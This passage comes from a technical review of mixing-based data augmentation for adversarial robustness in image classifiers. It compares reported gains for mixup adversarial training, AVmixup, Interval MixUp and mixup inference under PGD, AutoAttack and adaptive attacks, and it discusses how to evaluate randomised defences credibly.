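PGD adjusts both perturbations, each within the usual budget, to push the network's prediction for x′ as far as possible from the blended label. It can also adjust λ between 0.65 and 1, so the search covers part of the line between the two images and the space around it.

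Perturbing two examples separately before blending them lets an attack search a larger region than attacking the blend only if the attack can also adjust λ. Bunk and colleagues argue that the two perturbations enlarge the region, but with λ fixed the regions are the same. The total perturbation is then λδᵢ + (1 − λ)δⱼ, a weighted average of two changes that each stay within ε, so it also stays within ε. Setting δᵢ = δⱼ reaches every point that an attack on the blend could reach.

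Even with λ fixed, their version had 48.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, 1.1 points higher than blending first. Both methods search the same region, so the difference must come from how PGD moves through it (for instance, from its random starting point) or from chance variation between training runs.

The full method reached 54.0% accuracy under 100-step PGD, 4.2 points above adversarial training without mixing. Under AutoAttack it led by only 1.4 points (48.7% against 47.3%), and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower. On a wide network, it led by 1.8 points under ten-step PGD and 0.65 under AutoAttack (52.64% against 51.99%), with clean accuracy 1.1 points lower. The gain under AutoAttack seems real but small, and testing with PGD made it look about three times as large in both cases.

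A perturbation can push a blend towards one of its source images, so that the blended label no longer matches the blend's position. Bunk and colleagues also tried correcting the label for this, but gained only 0.05 points under AutoAttack. The shift is usually small because, in thousands of dimensions, a perturbation rarely points along the line between two particular images.

### Blending an image towards its own adversarial example

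Adversarial vertex mixup (AVmixup) uses only one image at a time. Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, wanted to stop networks from relying too heavily on patterns that happen to be useful in the adversarial training images. Their remedy is to soften the labels of images along the direction of attack. If δ is the perturbation that PGD finds for the image x, the method first defines a point beyond the adversarial example, the adversarial vertex:

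x_v = x + γδ

It then draws λ evenly between 0 and 1 and trains on

x̂ = λx + (1 − λ)x_v

ŷ = λ · s(y, 1) + (1 − λ) · s(y, 0.1)

where s(y, q) is a label that gives probability q to the right class and divides the rest equally among the others. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues set γ = 2, which puts the vertex twice as far from the image as the adversarial example. With ten classes, s(y, 0.1) gives every class a probability of 0.1, so the network should be completely undecided at the vertex. At the adversarial example itself, halfway along, the label is 55% for the right class and 5% for each of the others.

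A wide CIFAR-10 network was also tested at 8/255. The label-smoothing version was trained on ordinary adversarial examples, with 80% of each label on the correct class.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.88% | 62.68% | 47.69% | 46.34% | 47.35% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 87.28% | 66.09% | 53.49% | 50.87% | 50.60% |
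| AVmixup | 93.24% | 78.25% | 62.67% | 58.23% | 53.63% |

AVmixup was 11.9 points more accurate than adversarial training under 20-step PGD, but only 6.3 points more accurate under CW. Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 20 also lowered AVmixup's accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 1.4 for adversarial training. Both patterns suggest that a stronger attack would lower AVmixup's accuracy further. Label smoothing, which involves no blending, accounts for 4.5 of the 11.9 points and more than half of the gain under CW.

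Robust overfitting probably explains part of the rest. In Lee and colleagues' training curves, the baseline loses robust accuracy from about halfway through training, while AVmixup keeps improving. Rice and colleagues used early stopping and a slightly smaller network, and reached 57.7% with plain adversarial training under a 20-step PGD attack. The attack settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that AVmixup has little or no advantage over early stopping under PGD. AVmixup's clean accuracy of 93.24% is still much higher than early stopping usually gives.

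Lee and colleagues doubted that AVmixup would withstand other attacks. They suggested that networks trained on interpolated data become robust only to the kind of perturbation used in training, so AVmixup needs more varied adversarial examples. They combined it with Feature Scatter, which perturbs a batch of images jointly, based on how the images relate to each other. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way had 81.88% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 69.50% under 100-step CW.

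Such a large gap between two attacks with the same number of steps suggests that PGD was failing to find many of the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, the combined network was slightly more accurate under FGSM (78.92%) than on clean images (78.62%). Lee and colleagues attribute this to training on points far along the attack direction. Under 100-step CW, the network's accuracy was 31.22%.

They tested for gradient masking with transfer attacks, and AVmixup was more accurate under these attacks than under white-box PGD. As with IAT, that rules out only severe masking. They did not report results under AutoAttack, and the 69.50% is an upper limit on the combined network's robust accuracy. It is hard to believe that the true figure is that high, because it would put this 2020 network more than five points ahead of the best result that Rebuffi and colleagues obtained a year later without external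 images (64.20%, using artificial images from a generative model).

### Mixing in training for certified robustness

Certified robustness does not depend on testing with a strong enough attack, because it rests on a proof that no perturbation within a given size changes the prediction. Mixing can help certify more of a network's predictions, but a separate certification method provides the proofs.

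SmoothMix (2021), an early example, trains networks for randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. A larger majority provably withstands larger perturbations, a guarantee that averaging predictions over blends with other images does not provide. Like AVmixup, SmoothMix blends each image with a point in the direction of attack and gives that point a less confident label. This is meant to prevent overconfident predictions near the boundary between classes, which limit the size of the perturbations that the vote can provably withstand.

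Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, use a different kind of proof, interval bound propagation. It starts with a box that contains every image within ε of the original, and calculates a range for each value inside the network, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its input by weights W and adds b, a box with centre μ and half-width r becomes a box with

centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r

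where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. After the last layer, each class has a lowest and a highest possible score. If the lowest score of the right class is above the highest score of every other class, no perturbation within the box can change the answer. The ranges are usually wider than they need to be, so the method fails to certify many images that are in fact robust.

Their training method, Interval MixUp, blends two images and surrounds the result with a smaller box of half-width

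ε′ = |2λ − 1| · ε

The box is full size when the blend matches one of the images and shrinks to a point when the two are blended equally. With α = 0.3, the setting for CIFAR-100, its half-width averages 73% of ε. Full-size boxes around strongly blended images made training unstable, so the method requires less robustness there. Rebuffi and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training works poorly with heavy blending.

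The loss differs slightly from that of ordinary mixup. Krukowski and colleagues calculate the worst possible loss in the box once for each of the two labels, then average the two losses with weights λ and 1 − λ. Averaging the labels instead would give the same result with ordinary cross-entropy, but not here, because the worst scores for "cat" differ from the worst scores for "dog".

The certificates apply to unblended test images. Krukowski and colleagues plot the share of test images that a network both classifies correctly and certifies. They report that Interval MixUp raises this share well above that of interval training alone, almost to clean accuracy. These results come from the best networks with a single random seed. The task is also easier than usual because SHIELD learns a sequence of small tasks, such as ten groups of ten CIFAR-100 classes, and the user tells it which group each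 test image belongs to. The perturbation budget for training on CIFAR-100 was 0.005, about a sixth of 8/255.

SHIELD should also keep its certificates for old tasks while it learns new ones. Krukowski and colleagues state a theorem that a certificate remains valid if the new weights change the image's scores by no more than half the certified margin. As stated, the condition applies only to the scores at the image itself, but a certificate covers the whole box around it. New weights could leave the scores at the centre unchanged and still make them vary more towards the edges, so it is safest to recalculate the bounds after each task.

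On the CIFAR-100 tasks, Interval MixUp raised average accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.91% to 63.08% and clean accuracy from 64.24% to 67.45%. On rotated handwritten digits, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 85.64% to 82.91%. The attack results are difficult to interpret because the CIFAR-100 network had only 46.48% accuracy under FGSM, a far weaker attack than AutoAttack. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM figures to a mismatch between the attack's budget and the one used in training.

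### Mixing in the leading networks

Since 2021, the largest gains on CIFAR-10 have come with additional training images, including images from generative models. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group as the CutMix study, compared CutMix with generated images. The group trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set alone. Adding its images to adversarial training gave 63.58% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 60.07% for CutMix. Using both gave 64.20%, so CutMix added nearly three points without generated images and 0.62 points with them.

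They suggest that blends and patched images are too close to the training images to add much variety. Extra real photographs had a similar effect on the value of mixing. With 500,000 of them, CutMix lowered the smaller wide network's robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised the largest network's from 65.88% to 66.56%. A small network apparently has too little capacity to benefit from both extra photographs and mixing.

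CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a partial list of RobustBench results, gives accuracies of 71.1%, 70.7% and 66.1% for its top three CIFAR-10 networks under AutoAttack at 8/255. The third comes from a follow-up by Gowal and colleagues that focuses on generated images. The list is out of date, since the strongest network in Bunzel's comparison had already reached 75.28%, about 15 points more than CutMix achieved without extra images.

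Leaderboard scores cannot isolate the effect of mixing, because entries also differ in network, training set and training method. The comparison with and without generated images is more informative. In that comparison, CutMix adds well under one point when generated images are available.

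## Does blending the test image with other images stop an attack?

Blending a test image with other images protects a network from many attacks that ignore the blending, but from very few that take it into account. The main method, mixup inference (MI), raised an IAT network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.5% to 63.3% under PGD attacks computed on the network without blending. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the blended prediction, accuracy fell to 43.9%.

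### How mixup inference works

A network trained with mixup or IAT normally classifies a test image directly. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, argued that this makes too little use of what the network has learned about blends. Their method leaves the trained network unchanged and classifies a test image x in four steps:

1. Choose a class, then pick a random clean image s from that class.
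2. Blend the two images: x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)s, with the same λ every time.
3. Run the network on the blend and record the class probabilities.
4. Repeat with new images, average the probabilities and predict the class with the highest average.

Pang and colleagues averaged the network's predictions over 30 blends, so classifying each image took about 30 times the usual computation. On CIFAR-10, they set λ to 0.5 for mixup networks and 0.6 for IAT networks.

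The method has two basic variants, and in both the network first classifies x without blending. MI with predicted label (MI-PL) then takes every added image from the predicted class. MI with other labels (MI-OL) takes them from the remaining classes, each equally often.

MI-PL works best as a detector. Blending a real cat image with other cat images should leave the "cat" probability near 1. If an attacker has altered a dog image so that the model classifies it as a cat, the same blending should make that probability drop. A third version, MI-Combined, uses this drop to flag suspicious images. It applies MI-OL to those and classifies the rest without blending.

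### The ideal case

Suppose mixup training had worked perfectly, so that the network's probabilities for a blend of two clean images always matched the proportions of the blend. With ten classes, λ = 0.6 and MI-OL, a clean cat image contributes 0.6 to "cat" in every blend. The other 0.4 goes to one of the nine remaining classes at random, so each of them averages 0.4/9, or about 0.044, far below the 0.6 for "cat". In general, the right class has the highest average probability if λ is larger than one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.1 here.

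Now suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ that makes the undefended network see a dog. Pang and colleagues describe two mechanisms that should weaken the attack:

- **Perturbation shrinkage.** The blend contains only λδ, so a budget of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255.
- **Input transfer.** The attacker computed δ for the cat image alone. In the blends it acts on a cat overlaid with a ship or a frog, far from the original image, where the same pattern may do less harm.

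MI-OL has a further advantage over MI-PL. Because the network predicted "dog", MI-OL adds no dogs, and one added image in nine shows a cat. Without the perturbation's effect, the average probability would be 0.644 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". For the attack to succeed, the shrunken perturbation must move more than 0.32 of the probability from "cat" to "dog". MI-PL adds only dogs, so the averages would be 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and moving just over 0.1 is enough.

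### Results when the attack ignores the blending

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks and tested them on 1,000 random CIFAR-10 test images with an attack budget of 8/255. Their main tests used an oblivious PGD attack, computed on the network without blending. They compared MI with other random changes to the test image, which were tuned to give similar clean accuracy and, like MI, averaged over 30 runs.

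The table shows accuracy under 200 PGD steps. In the targeted attack, PGD pushes each image towards one particular wrong class. "Random crops" is the better of two published methods that crop the image and then pad or resize it.

| Training | Change at test time | Clean | PGD | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | None | 93.8% | 3.1% | 1% or less |
| | Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 8.8% | 27.9% |
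| | Random rotation | 82.0% | 18.2% | 26.5% |
| | Random crops | 83.3% | 28.3% | 48.9% |
| | MI-OL | 83.9% | 18.3% | 50.8% |
| | MI-Combined | 82.9% | 30.7% | 49.4% |
| IAT | None | 89.7% | 42.5% | 61.9% |
| | Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 53.5% | 69.0% |
| | Random rotation | 83.4% | 55.9% | 67.4% |
| | Random crops | 83.9% | 60.3% | 71.6% |
| | MI-OL | 84.2% | 63.3% | 74.5% |
| Standard | MI-OL | 81.6% | 6.1% | 23.2% |
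| Adversarial | MI-OL | 81.2% | 55.1% | 66.4% |

Under untargeted PGD, MI-OL raised accuracy by 15 points on the mixup network and 21 on the IAT network, but lowered clean accuracy by 10 and 5.5 points. Random crops did better than MI-OL on the mixup network. On the IAT network, they added 18 points, and even Gaussian noise added 11. PGD had fitted each perturbation to one exact image, and almost any random change to the image seems to spoil some of these perturbations.

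The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. MI-OL raised the IAT network's accuracy from 24.0% to 42.5%, and one of the cropping methods raised it to 41.3%.

The last two rows of the table are ablations. Pang and colleagues applied MI-OL to networks trained without blends, and accuracy was 12 points lower than with mixup training in one case and 8 points lower than with IAT in the other. They concluded that MI exploits the linear behaviour that mixup training produces and does not simply add randomness. Training on blends clearly helps a network to classify blends, but the results for random crops show that randomness can help considerably without any mixing at test time. Pang and colleagues did not report the adversarially trained network's accuracy without MI, so the ablation does not show how much MI improved it.

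### The first adaptive test

Pang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the blending. With enough blends, the defended prediction is the average

F_MI(x) = E[F(λx + (1 − λ)s)]

where F is the network and E averages over the added images s. Its gradient is

∇F_MI(x) = λ · E[∇F(u)], with u = λx + (1 − λ)s

The attacker can estimate this gradient by averaging ∇F over several blends, then take a PGD step along its sign. Averaging gradients over random draws is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and is the standard way to attack randomised defences.

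The paper's appendix describes this attack, but the experiments used a different one. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed from the source code that the program ran PGD separately for different added images and averaged the finished perturbations. Pang and colleagues said they did this because clipping pixel values to the valid range affects the perturbation differently for each added image. Under the attack they used, the IAT network with MI-OL was roughly 57% accurate, still about 14 points above the same network without MI.

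Averaging the perturbations from separate attacks can give a much weaker attack than averaging gradients. Suppose the loss gradient for one pixel value is 5, −1 and −1 at three different blends. The average is 1, so an attack that averages gradients raises the pixel value by the full step, which increases the average loss. Separate attacks on each blend keep only the sign of each gradient. If each moves the pixel value by the full budget of 8/255, one raises it and the other two lower it. The average change is −2.7/255, which has the wrong sign and uses only a third of the budget.

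If 30 separate attacks each raised or lowered a pixel value at random, the average change would typically be only about 1.2/255. Real perturbations of the same image probably agree in direction more often than chance. But each attack computes its later gradients at points that the averaged perturbation never reaches.

### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the adaptive attack did not suit the defence, because its result (57%) was close to the oblivious attack's (63%). An attacker who knows the defence should almost always do much better than one who ignores it.

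Their own attack treated the blending as part of the network. At each step, it drew new images, blended them with the current adversarial image, averaged the outputs and computed the gradient of the loss through the whole calculation. It used as many blends as the defence itself. After 50 steps of 1/255, the IAT network with MI-OL had 43.9% accuracy, compared with 42.5% without MI. (They describe the defence as averaging 15 blends, where Pang and colleagues report 30, but they worked from the code that Pang and colleagues had released.)

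The remaining 1.4 points may not be a real gain. With a sample of 1,000 images, as Pang and colleagues used, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Tramèr and colleagues also expected that more steps or repeated attacks would reduce accuracy further. They did not try this because of the computation required. With 15 blends, 50 steps already take 750 gradient computations per image.

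Random draws can also make an attack look too strong. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on another randomised defence, points out that an image may be misclassified only because of an unlucky draw, and recommends checking each apparent success with many draws. The true figure could therefore be slightly above or below 43.9%, but it is very unlikely to be near 63%. Even if the 1.4-point gain is real, blending lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and takes many times the computing.

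Tramèr and colleagues tested only the version that the inventors recommended to them, MI-OL on the IAT network. They did not test MI-Combined or MI on an ordinary mixup network. But without MI, an ordinary mixup network has only 3.1% accuracy under PGD, so any lasting robustness would have to come from the blending alone.

The original claims have persisted to some extent since the re-evaluation. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) describes MI as a method that reduces the strength of adversarial attacks.

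### Why the two mechanisms fail

The added images change from one prediction to the next, but the average prediction over all possible added images is a fixed function of x. This function is differentiable wherever the network is, except where the network's first, unblended prediction changes and MI-OL draws the added images from a different set of classes. PGD can therefore attack this function much as it attacks an ordinary network.

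Perturbation shrinkage does not slow PGD down. Multiplying the gradient by λ = 0.6 makes it smaller but does not change the sign of any entry, and PGD uses only the signs. So each step has the same direction and size as it would without λ, and the attacker can still change x by the full 8/255.

Blending shrinks the perturbation to 4.8/255, but it also weakens the evidence for the right class. In the ideal case, the cat class leads every other class by 0.6 − 0.044 = 0.556 on the clean cat image, compared with a lead of 1 in the undefended network. If the network's gradients are as large at the blends as at the original image, the attacker is no worse off, because the perturbation keeps 60% of its effect and has to overcome only 56% of the lead.

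Input transfer is a problem only for an attacker who computes the perturbation for the wrong input. An adaptive attacker looks for one perturbation that works on the blends as a group. Because 60% of every blend comes from the same image, a pattern that hides the cat in one blend probably helps to hide it in the others. The attack would be difficult if different blends required conflicting changes. If the gradients at 30 blends pointed in unrelated directions, their average would be about 5.5 times shorter than a single gradient. The fall to 43.9% suggests that the conflicts are small, although Tramèr and colleagues did not measure them.

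### Can randomness help at all?

Mixup inference is one of many defences that randomly change the test image. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) list it among those whose original tests were too weak, and investigate why such defences fail.

Earlier researchers had broken five randomised defences by averaging gradients over many random draws. Other researchers later attacked the same defences without the averaging. They used a single draw per step and changed the step size, and in some cases added steps, to compensate. These attacks still succeeded on 96% to 100% of the images. Against one defence, the new attack needed 200 gradient computations to match the result of the original attack, which had used 30,000. An attack with many small steps uses a new random draw at each step, so it averages over the draws anyway.

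Adding more randomness to a defence makes such simple attacks less effective. But large random changes also cause mistakes on clean images, so developers train the network on randomly changed images to restore its accuracy. Gao and colleagues show that this training removes the protection, and prove it in a simple setting.

In that setting, each input is a single number. One class has a mean of 1 and the other a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the undefended classifier labels each input by its sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 before classification, and training moves the decision threshold from 0 to 1 to allow for the shift. The table applies the paper's formulas to an attacker who can move the input by 0.5 and a defence whose random number has a standard deviation of 1.

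| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, after training | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| After training, with majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Accuracy under attack is lower with the random shift than without it. The shift seems to help in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use to measure robustness, because the defence makes many mistakes before any attack begins and the remaining correct answers tend to be harder to overturn. A majority vote over many random draws removes these extra mistakes and restores the undefended classifier, with exactly its original robustness.

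Mixup inference also averages many predictions from a network trained on blends, so it most resembles the last row. The proof does not cover blending, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs from ten ImageNet classes. One of their defences applied up to six random transformations to each image, and attacks on it succeeded almost every time once the network had trained on transformed images.

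Randomness can even help an attacker who can resubmit the same image. If a network classifies an adversarial image correctly 95% of the time, the chance that it does so 20 times in a row is 36%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". A deterministic network produces the same output every time, so resubmitting the image gains the attacker nothing.

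Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness contributes to the robustness of three well-known defences. For each one, they made a deterministic version that used the same random numbers for every prediction, and attacked both versions with PGD.

- Randomised smoothing was about equally robust in both versions when it took its vote over five or more noisy copies.
- A defence that adds noise and then cleans up the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, gave nearly identical results in both versions.
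- DiffPure adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. It had 88% accuracy with random noise, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Three patterns were as good as random noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the removal of noise. But the results could also mean that changing the noise between steps made the attack less effective without removing adversarial examples, in which case the 88% figure is too high.

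*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect that deterministic versions can do as well. It proves that, with high probability, a majority vote over random draws fixed in advance is nearly as robust as the randomised classifier. The number of draws must grow with the logarithm of the number of perturbations available to the attacker. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by a whole number from −8 to 8, that logarithm is about 8,700. The theorem seems to require far more draws than the five that were enough for Lucas and colleagues.

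### The case for randomness

Other theoretical results favour randomised classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) shows that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better against attack. The paper's randomised classifier had 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adaptive PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves the weaker but more general result that the best randomised classifier is at least as robust as the best deterministic one.

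These results are about a different use of randomness, in which the defender has several classifiers with different weaknesses and picks one at random after the attacker has settled on an image. The attacker then has to find a perturbation that fools as many of them as possible. Mixup inference loses most of this advantage by averaging 30 blends, because the attacker can predict the average quite well without knowing the random draws.

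Averaging can also be worse than picking at random. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random choice among several classifiers is never less robust than the least robust of them. It also constructs two simple classifiers whose average is less robust than either one. The guarantee for random choice is modest and applies to one attempt per image, so an attacker with unlimited attempts can keep trying until the weakest classifier is chosen.

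Randomness is more useful when the attacker knows less. Sharad, Truong and colleagues tested three defences that change the image at random in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018). All three worked against attackers who did not know about the defence, but failed against white-box attackers. More randomness forced the white-box attacks to use more steps or larger perturbations.

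An attacker who sees only the network's scores can also average out the randomness by making more queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with Square Attack, averaging up to ten queries at each step and using up to 10,000 per image. The attack succeeded on almost 80% of images against one earlier randomised defence and about 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which multiplies the network's scores by a random factor, resisted the attack better. Pang and colleagues concentrated on oblivious and white-box attacks and cited earlier evidence that randomness resists black-box ones.

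### Why noise allows a proof and blending does not

Randomised smoothing also combines a network's answers over random versions of an image, but it comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and predict the class that the network chooses most often. If the network classifies noisy copies of x correctly with probability p, which must be above one half, no perturbation with a straight-line length below

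R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the prediction. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for example, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The formula makes no assumptions about the network. In practice p is an estimate from many noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

The proof works because the noisy copies of neighbouring images overlap. If a perturbation δ has length σ, the noise around x and the noise around x + δ share 62% of their probability. A network that is right on 90% of the copies of x therefore can't be wrong on most copies of x + δ, since many of those copies could just as well have come from x. The worst possible network puts all of its mistakes where copies of x + δ are likely and copies of x are unlikely, and even that network would be right on 61% of the copies of x + δ. *Hierarchical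 Randomized Smoothing* (2023) states this rule about where the worst network's mistakes fall for any kind of random change, not only Gaussian noise.

Blending with images from a finite set doesn't produce such overlap. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so x has at most 50,000 possible blends for a given λ. Perturbing x by δ shifts every blend by λδ. A shifted blend matches an original blend only if δ equals (1 − λ)/λ times the difference between two training images, which is two thirds of the difference when λ = 0.6.

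Because CIFAR-10 training images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, a match between two of them would require changing some value by at least 0.141, 4.5 times the usual budget. Two very similar images of the same class might produce a match within the budget, but there are only finitely many such perturbations, and the attacker can easily avoid them.

Without any overlap between the blends of x and those of x + δ, a network could classify every blend of x correctly and every blend of x + δ incorrectly. The averaged prediction for x, however confident, therefore guarantees nothing about the prediction for x + δ. A proof of robustness would have to use something else, such as bounds calculated from the network's weights or Gaussian noise added to the blends.

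A defence without a certificate can still be robust. Lucas and colleagues point out that randomised smoothing also loses its proof if the noise patterns are fixed and the attacker knows them, yet their fixed version withstood PGD about as well as the random one. The evidence against mixup inference comes from the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

Randomised smoothing has limits too. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correct for perturbations up to length 0.5, using a network with 67% clean accuracy. The certified share was 37% at length 1.0 and 12% at length 3.0. A CIFAR-10 perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has length 1.74, so the usual budget is demanding for this method.

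Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved that the difficulty is partly fundamental. If a certificate uses only how often each class wins under random noise, the largest per-pixel budget it can usefully cover shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, one over that square root is about 4.6/255, but the theorem omits a constant factor, so this is not an exact limit.

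### Later defences at test time

Some more recent test-time defences change the image or the network in ways other than blending but, like mixup inference, look strong only until an attack targets a smooth average of their predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines one that uses a lot of randomness and combines several predictions with an operation called CrossMax. A direct attack on the full defence had trouble converging because CrossMax masks the gradients. The successful attack replaced CrossMax with a simple average, averaged the gradients over 100 random draws, and transferred the resulting images to the full defence.

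Reported gains can be small when researchers test their own defences against attacks that average gradients. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) describes a defence that projects a trained network's internal features onto selected directions at test time. It reports a consistent improvement of 1 to 2% on CIFAR-10 under an attack that averages gradients over random transformations. Mixup inference gained far more, 21 points, under an oblivious attack, but the smaller gain is a more credible kind of result because the attack took the defence into account.

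*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) uses a stricter test for its own method. It runs several attacks, including PGD with averaged gradients, AutoAttack on the defended network, and an attack that needs only the predicted class. An image counts as robust only if it withstands every attack, as in AutoAttack. Under this rule, mixup inference on the IAT network would score at most 43.9%.

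## How can one tell whether a claimed gain is real?

A gain in robustness is credible if it holds under several strong and different attacks, including at least one that targets the whole defence. Papers on new mixing methods often report accuracy only under FGSM, an attack that can show that a network is vulnerable but not that it is robust.

### What mixing papers test

*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) reports that FGSM is the attack researchers use most often to test image augmentation, and it calls the results inconclusive. Methods that blend whole images performed best on CIFAR-100, while SaliencyMix, which pastes patches, performed best on ImageNet.

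Uddin, Monira and colleagues (2020), in *SaliencyMix*, changed CutMix so that the pasted patch always contains the most eye-catching point of its source image. On ImageNet, their method had 32.96% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 31.0% for CutMix, 24.4% for mixup and 8.2% for standard training. They did not state the perturbation budget or test any other attack.

Puzzle Mix, another 2020 paper whose method selects salient regions, does report PGD results. On CIFAR-100, a version that included some adversarial training had 52.8% accuracy under FGSM but 9.8% under seven-step PGD.

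Later papers have mostly kept the one-step test. *Adversarial AutoMixup* (Qin, Jin and colleagues, 2023) introduces AdAutoMix, which trains a second network to produce blends that the classifier finds difficult. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, and the blends do not have to stay within a perturbation budget. *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts eye-catching patches out of an image, blends them with fractal patterns and mixes them back into the same image. During training, the method also switches at random to mixup, CutMix or a similar method.

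Both papers give FGSM results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, and the second repeats the figures of the first for the older methods:

| Training | Clean | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.45% | 11.76% |
| FMix (pastes irregular shapes) | 78.91% | 11.65% |
| Puzzle Mix | 79.96% | 19.48% |
| AutoMix | 80.02% | 17.33% |
| AdAutoMix | 81.55% | 24.34% |
| S²-FracMix | 82.74% | 27.48% |

*AutoMix* (2021) and Qin and colleagues both cite the original mixup paper, by Zhang and colleagues, as the model for this test. Zhang and colleagues also ran a ten-step attack, which defeated their mixup network almost every time. Qin and colleagues adopted the one-step attack but not the ten-step one.

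The table also has no row for ordinary mixup or for a network trained without mixing. Mixup alone often raises FGSM accuracy considerably, and S²-FracMix uses mixup on some of its training images, so part of its lead may come from mixup.

Islam and colleagues do report a stronger attack in their appendix. Its setup follows *PixMix* (2021), which mixes training images with fractals and other complex pictures. The attack takes 20 PGD steps at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 10.8% for S²-FracMix, 7.1% for PixMix, 3.2% for standard training, 3.0% for CutMix and 2.6% for mixup. S²-FracMix is ahead under PGD as well, but it still misclassifies about nine images in ten at this small budget.

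On ImageNet, the same attack reduced every network that *PixMix* tested to zero accuracy, including those trained with mixup and CutMix. Uddin and colleagues had measured 24.4% and 31.0% accuracy for these two methods under FGSM. The SaliencyMix, AdAutoMix and S²-FracMix papers do not report AutoAttack results. SaliencyMix appeared in the same year as AutoAttack, but the other two appeared years later.

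Accuracy under FGSM alone is an upper limit on robust accuracy. The FGSM results show that CutMix fails on at least 88% of CIFAR-100 images at 8/255, but they do not show that S²-FracMix is more robust than CutMix, because the true robust accuracy of both could be zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to illustrate the linearity of networks, not as a strong attack for evaluating defences.

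Islam and colleagues also treat their FGSM result as confirmation of a theory. They derive an approximate penalty on the curvature of the loss and predict larger gains under corruption and attack than on clean images. But the derivation averages over random fractal patterns, so it concerns typical changes to an image rather than the worst-case change an attacker looks for.

### Checks on the attack

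Trying another attack can only lower the estimate of robust accuracy, so a reader needs to know whether the researchers tried hard enough to lower it. Carlini and colleagues published a long checklist for such evaluations in 2019. They warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the best defences do not pass them all. The checks below matter most for mixing methods and are listed roughly in the order a reader can apply them to a results table.

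PGD needs enough steps for the model's accuracy to stop falling. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy further, the attack had not finished. Carlini and colleagues expect white-box attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet to finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, although an attack on one defence took a million. They see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

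Restarting PGD from several random points makes the attack more likely to succeed, because a single run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the network still classifies the image correctly. Ten starting points are usually enough. An image counts as robust only if none of the runs causes a misclassification.

An attack may raise the loss without changing the prediction. Suppose PGD can reach two points near a cat image. At the first, the network gives "cat" 40% and each of the nine other classes about 6.7%. At the second, it gives "cat" 45% and "dog" 50%. Only the second is an adversarial example, but PGD with cross-entropy loss would select the first, where the loss is higher (0.92 against 0.80). The CW loss, which compares the score for "cat" with the highest other score, would select the second. This matters for mixing methods because they train networks to spread probability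 over several classes.

Targeted attacks, which push the image towards each wrong class in turn, can also avoid the problem. Adding I-FGSM to PGD contributes almost nothing, because the two differ only in PGD's random start.

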